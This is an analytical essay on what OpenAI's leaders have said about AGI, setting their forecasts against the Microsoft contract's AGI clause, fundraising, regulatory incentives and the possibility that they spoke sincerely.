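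Altman seems to think that one step in that direction could matter a great deal. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human comprehension and control. Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, without something going wrong. If starting RSI is dangerous, then the date on which someone starts it matters. That date may have nothing to do with AGI, which would leave his complaint about the term intact, but it would still contradict the general claim that progress is too smooth for any date to be important.

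The argument supports the modest conclusion that "Is this AGI?" is a bad question to ask about a new model unless the person asking says what would count as AGI. Walsh, who agreed with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, doubts that there will ever be a single test for intelligence that is meant to be general.

### Predicting something he won't define

A person can consistently call a term vague and predict that it will soon apply. Someone who thinks "middle-aged" is hopelessly vague can still say confidently that a man of 30 will be middle-aged in twenty years, because every sensible definition includes 50. A forecast of AGI could be consistent in the same way if it meant that systems would soon satisfy all the usual definitions. Altman has not made that claim, and he commits himself to much more in some forecasts than in others.

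| Altman's forecast | What would count | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: AGI sooner than most people think | Not stated | No, without a date or a definition |
| January 2025: AGI probably by January 2029 | AI that does what highly skilled people do in important jobs | Partly, given an agreed list of jobs |
| June 2025: in 2026, systems that can work out "novel insights" | Stated without using the term AGI | Yes, case by case |
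| February 2026: AGI is "pretty close" | Not stated | No |
| August 2026: an internal AGI by the end of the year | Whatever Altman would call AGI | Only by asking him |

The definition behind the January 2025 forecast comes from Summify's summary of the Bloomberg interview. It doesn't specify whether the AI must do whole jobs or only parts of them, but a system that could only draft emails would not meet it.

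The June forecast from *The Gentle Singularity* is the most useful of the five, and it doesn't mention AGI. It came true in 2026, when Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Readers can dispute how much that example proves, but the claim in dispute is clear. This partly supports Altman's view that people would do better to talk about particular abilities. It also makes his habit of returning to AGI harder to excuse. He conceded in December 2025 that the term is "very hard for all of us to stop using", according to The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*.

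Altman's two statements to Forbes, made within a few days of each other, are the hardest to defend. He said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, and also that building it would take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Both can be true only if "AGI" means something different in each statement. Altman had warned in June 2025 that the same person often defines the term differently, as he did here.

Altman's DealBook prediction, that AGI would arrive sooner and matter "much less" than people expected, depends on how AGI is defined. An easier definition can be met sooner, by a system that matters less, so Altman could make both halves of the prediction come true by choosing an easy one. It is hard to believe that a system meeting the 2019 contract's definition would matter much less than expected.

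### Vague terms in contracts

A contract can still use the term without public agreement on what it means, because the parties can write their own definition and choose someone to apply it. It can also set a threshold when progress is smooth, just as the law sets a blood alcohol limit for drivers and penalizes crossing it, even though blood alcohol rises continuously. Under the AGI clause, the date of AGI would have mattered to Microsoft because the contract attached consequences to it, whether or not anything else in the world changed that day.

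Courts also tolerate a good deal of vagueness. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often cite, terms need only give a court some basis for finding a breach and choosing a remedy. Many merger agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect", without giving a figure for "material". In Akorn v. Fresenius, a 2018 case, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied that phrase to a drug maker whose profits had collapsed after it agreed to a sale. The judge compared the company's results with its earlier ones and with those of its competitors, and let the buyer withdraw.

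A judge deciding whether a system was AGI would have had less to go on than one deciding whether a company had suffered a "material adverse effect", who could use quarterly accounts and earlier rulings. No court has interpreted the contract's definition of AGI, and the definition does not settle hard cases such as physical work. The first dispute would have set the precedent, with billions of dollars at stake. Still, a judge could have heard economists and engineers and reached a decision. American courts also generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, which would have given Microsoft an argument against a plainly opportunistic declaration of AGI.

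The companies could have made the term "AGI" less vague by naming a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled being inspired by Alan Turing's 1950 paper, in which Turing set aside the question of what intelligence is and asked whether a person could tell a machine from a human in conversation. The interviewer remarked that AI had passed that point long ago. Yet people still argue about AGI, which suggests that a precise test can settle a different question from the one its users cared about.

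ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, shows the same difficulty with current systems. Astra scored 99.9% on it with an enhanced harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, but 66% with the standard one. If a contract had defined AGI as a score of 95% without specifying the harness, lawyers could have argued over whether Astra met the threshold. If the contract had specified the enhanced harness, Microsoft would have lost rights even though the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the benchmark measures exploring, modelling an environment, setting goals and planning, which are useful abilities in an employee but far less than a job requires.

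Altman's argument does weigh against a contract that depends too much on one date. In June 2025 he treated 2026 and 2028 as equally good years in which to declare AGI. The difference may be harmless in a speech, but under the October 2025 terms it would have been worth two years of revenue share to Microsoft.

### Would superintelligence make a better trigger?

In the December 2025 interview, Altman proposed moving on from AGI to superintelligence. His candidate definition was a system that would do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory.

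Altman's definition improves on the Charter's in one respect: it specifies that the comparison is with the best humans, who may use AI. The bar is also too high for a
merely useful office assistant to meet through a generous reading of "most".

It would be much worse as a contractual trigger. The US Constitution does not allow a machine to be president, so a panel would have to judge how well one would have done. Voters disagree even about actual presidents, whose full records they can see. A company's results can be measured, but profits depend on luck and take years to come in, and nobody can rerun the same years with a different chief executive. Scientific research is the most promising of the three tests. One could give a machine and a team of leading scientists equal budgets and compare their discoveries after five years, though a panel would still have to weigh one large discovery against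 several small ones. In all three, beating "any person" means beating the best possible candidate, whom the panel may not be able to find.

Altman may never have meant the definition for a contract, and it conveys what he has in mind better than "smarter than humans" does. But he now wants rules that would need a workable threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. On the December podcast Altman said that governments would have to impose such limits, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

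A series of steps suits continuous progress better than a single AGI threshold, because a mistake about any one step does less harm. But each step still needs a definition, and someone has to decide when a model has reached it. A laboratory that had to stop at a step while its rivals caught up would have as much reason to dispute that decision as Microsoft once had to dispute a finding of AGI.

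## The incentives critics saw in how OpenAI spoke of AGI

Critics attributed what OpenAI's leaders said about AGI to the company's interests. They suspected OpenAI of using the prospect of AGI to bargain with Microsoft, keeping the definition loose so it could declare AGI when convenient, playing the term down to avoid regulation, and talking it up to raise money. If OpenAI could gain both by playing AGI down and by talking it up, almost anything Altman said would serve some interest, so a remark that fits a motive is not enough to show that the motive was real.

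### Bargaining with Microsoft

Under the original contract, a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest technology. OpenAI could benefit from the possibility of a declaration without making one. In mid-2025, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and The Information described a finding of AGI by OpenAI's board as the only risk to that access. Without this risk, Microsoft could have waited during the restructuring talks while OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's consent, grew more anxious for a deal.

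Even an unlikely declaration of AGI could worry Microsoft. Suppose Microsoft valued its remaining access at $50 billion and saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI, win the resulting lawsuit and end that access. The expected loss would be $5 billion, and Microsoft could sensibly make concessions worth up to that much to remove the clause.

Press reports from the time fit this account. According to Goldman, Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. In June 2025, one of WIRED's sources called the clause OpenAI's ultimate leverage, and another said Microsoft didn't expect OpenAI to reach AGI by 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had considered whether an AI coding agent could justify invoking the clause. This is the strongest evidence for the first of the four suspicions, because few outsiders would have called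 a coding agent AGI. But the sources were anonymous, and discussing an option internally is different from threatening to use it. In public, Altman admitted only to "points of tension".

OpenAI probably didn't design the clause as a bargaining tool. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause became valuable in negotiations as AI improved. In October 2025 Microsoft secured rights to models made after AGI and gave up, among other things, its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. That looks like a trade, though the companies have never disclosed which concessions they exchanged for which.

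Bargaining poorly explains what Altman said in public. In August 2025, while the talks with Microsoft were unfinished, he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term, which would have done little to make Microsoft fear that OpenAI would declare AGI.

### The unpublished paper on levels of AI

A loose definition would have made it easier for OpenAI's board to declare AGI when it chose. The main evidence that OpenAI valued this freedom is WIRED's June 2025 account of *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, a paper that OpenAI researchers had written but the company had not released.

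WIRED had seen a September 2024 version of the paper. It sorted AI systems into five levels rather than offering a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague and too binary. It placed many of OpenAI's models at the first level, meaning they used language fluently and did a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Some models were approaching the second level, which included tasks that might take a trained expert an hour. The paper also covered how each level might affect work, education and politics.

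WIRED's sources said that such specific statements could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI and so weakened its position with Microsoft. For example, if OpenAI had published the paper in late 2024 and its board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked which level the new system had reached and why the company had recently placed its models near the bottom of the scale. The paper did not equate AGI with any level, but Microsoft could have judged the declaration against OpenAI's own scale.

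OpenAI told WIRED that the five levels were an early attempt at classification, not a scientific research paper. Companies shelve drafts for many reasons, and OpenAI had not hidden the general idea, since Altman mentioned a five-level scale in interviews. But that public scale mostly names kinds of system, such as chatbots and agents, without specifying how well they must perform, so it would have been much less useful to Microsoft's lawyers than the draft.

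The paper also counts in Altman's favour. He may have had tactical reasons for making a similar argument publicly in 2025, but OpenAI's researchers had already concluded on technical grounds by September 2024 that AGI was too vague a term and that degrees of ability were more informative.

### Avoiding regulation

Max Tegmark, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. In August 2025 he told Goldman that he saw Altman's criticism of the term AGI as a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept making its systems stronger, not as scientific humility. He thought it was in AI companies' interest to discuss AGI only in private with their investors. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug.

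The mechanism is plausible, because legislators who want to restrict AGI have to define it, which is harder if the best-known company in the field dismisses the word. Voters may also worry less about "a smooth exponential" than about machines that can replace them. OpenAI did want lighter rules by then. In May 2023 Altman had urged senators to create an agency to license the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

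But Altman's own statements fit poorly with a campaign to calm people down. In June 2025, two months before Tegmark's comments, he had written publicly that humanity was close to building superintelligence, which sounds more alarming than AGI. A company also can't escape the extra duties in the European Union's AI Act by disputing what AGI means, because they apply to general-purpose models above a threshold of training compute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made no claim about motive when he told Goldman that building systems smarter than any human is dangerous "whatever you call this".

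In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender instead argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate limits on regulation, such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They and Tegmark could all be right if OpenAI stressed the promise to some officials and the vagueness to others. Showing that would take a record of which officials heard which message, and neither article provides one.

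### Raising money

AI companies need money years before their spending pays off, and investors have to decide which company is likely to build the most valuable systems. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an analysis on a Chinese technology site, describes a cycle in which AGI requires computing power, computing power requires capital, and capital goes to the company that seems closest to AGI. Claiming to be near AGI is therefore also a way to raise money. TMTPost put OpenAI's expected spending on computing in 2026 at $50 billion.

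OpenAI was courting investors when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, it had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted the analyst Nate Elliott, who said OpenAI had few other places to look for the capital it needed. Anthropic had raised money in May at a $965 billion valuation, according to TMTPost, and had overtaken OpenAI in coding tools. On 16 September, less than two weeks after Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

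Toby Walsh told Information Age that the term AGI still mattered to OpenAI because the company had to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Siegler likewise thought Brockman was using a marketing term for marketing. The term's vagueness also helps, because "Welcome to the AGI era" can excite investors, but a disappointed shareholder would struggle to prove it false in court, whereas a false statement about revenue could lead to a lawsuit.

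The planned listing is weaker evidence than it first appears. On 11 September Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 and that, given "everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, adds that OpenAI had reportedly been leaning towards a delay since June. If Brockman's remark was meant to sell shares to the public, it came too early. The private round is a more plausible incentive, since a higher valuation lets a company raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. At a valuation of $852 billion, $20 billion buys about 2.3% of OpenAI, and at $1.25 trillion it buys 1.6%.

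In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because of weak investor interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI may still have spoken of AGI to attract investors, but the weak interest suggests that professional investors put little value on such talk.

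Hanna and Bender's criticism goes beyond OpenAI. They call AGI a vague label for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they argue that it helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public money. They think definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The $100 billion profit test fits that description well, but the Charter definition fits it less well because OpenAI published it more than a year before Microsoft invested.

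They also wrote in June 2025 that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", and described chatbots as good only at predicting words. That part is outdated now that Astra can, as Axios reported, lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and build a 3D scene by operating ordinary software. Their point about money still holds, because a company can exaggerate what a capable product does as easily as it can exaggerate a useless one.

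### Microsoft's reasons to call AGI distant

Microsoft had the opposite interest, because it kept its licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue as long as nobody declared AGI. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed the idea of "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, covered in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. He wanted to judge AI by economic growth instead, and suggested 10% a year as the real benchmark, when developed economies were growing by about 2%.

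That test would have suited Microsoft well. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so 10% growth might come long after a system met the contract's definition, and Microsoft would have kept its rights in the meantime. Windows Central reported that Nadella also distinguished knowledge workers from knowledge work. He accepted that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work, such as sorting email, but expected people to move on to other things. On that view, a machine could do most of what office workers do now and Nadella might still not call it AGI.

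His objection to self-certification was still sound. When he made it, OpenAI's board could decide on its own that OpenAI had reached AGI, and eight months later the companies agreed on an expert panel that addressed this problem. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had no stake in the contract, also argued that economic effects matter more than a declared milestone. And Microsoft's staff did not always follow the company's interest in making AGI seem remote. In 2023 its researchers published a paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

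### The order of events

The contract gave OpenAI less and less to gain from declaring AGI, while its leaders' claims grew bolder.

| Period | What OpenAI could gain under the contract by declaring AGI | What its leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | Its board could end Microsoft's access to new technology | Altman: AGI is coming soon, but the term is poor |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | An end to the revenue share and Microsoft's research rights, if the panel agreed | Altman: "basically" built, then not literally |
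| Since 27 April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Altman: an "irrelevant marketing term"; Brockman: "the AGI era" |

Brockman made his boldest claims about AGI after a declaration could no longer weaken Microsoft's rights. If OpenAI's leaders had spoken of AGI mainly to weaken those rights, their boldest claims should have come earlier. The newsletter Tech Trenches counted 129 days between the April agreement and the Astra launch, and called the dates "a sequence, not a motive".

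More plausibly, the AGI clause had made OpenAI's leaders careful. While the October terms were in force, any lawyer would have advised Brockman not to say anything that might count as a declaration. Altman's quick retreat from his February remark to Forbes fits this explanation, though he may simply have regretted exaggerating. The end of the clause left Brockman free to speak in September but doesn't explain why he wanted to.

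Too much else had changed by then to isolate his reason. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and was much more capable than the models OpenAI was selling in April. OpenAI had also filed for a listing and was seeking money at a higher valuation. Separating these causes would require a case where only one of them changed, such as a launch of the same model in March 2026, with the panel still in place. OpenAI's internal messages about the launch might also help, as the exhibits in Musk v. Altman did for earlier years.

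Statements by people outside the contract offer a rough comparison. As Altman turned against AGI talk in the summer of 2025, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called AGI overhyped, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman linked the change of mood to GPT-5's disappointing launch. Days after the much stronger Astra appeared, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". None of them had rights that depended on the AGI clause, though Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI. The talk seems to have followed the apparent strength of the latest models more closely than the contract. That can't fully explain Altman's statements, since he had called AGI a "sloppy" term seven months before GPT-5.

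### Did they simply mean it?

Altman and Brockman may have sincerely disagreed about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In an interview with Stratechery recorded before the Astra announcement, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". He described it similarly at the launch and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had estimated in August that the company was 80% of the way, according to TMTPost. Altman thought OpenAI was not quite there but would be by the end of the year.

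Three colleagues applying a vague word to the same research could easily give answers like these. A planned campaign would probably have been more consistent. The podcast in which Altman called AGI an irrelevant marketing term came out two days before the launch, although TMTPost presents him as tempering the celebration after Brockman's announcement. If Altman had intended to sell Astra as AGI, he would have had good reason to withhold that opinion until after the launch.

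The simplest explanation is that the two men believed what they said, which requires no hidden plan. Sincerity would explain less about how they chose to say it. Brockman could have just given his opinion when a reporter asked, but he chose to close a product launch with a slogan. He could have believed the slogan and still used it for commercial reasons.
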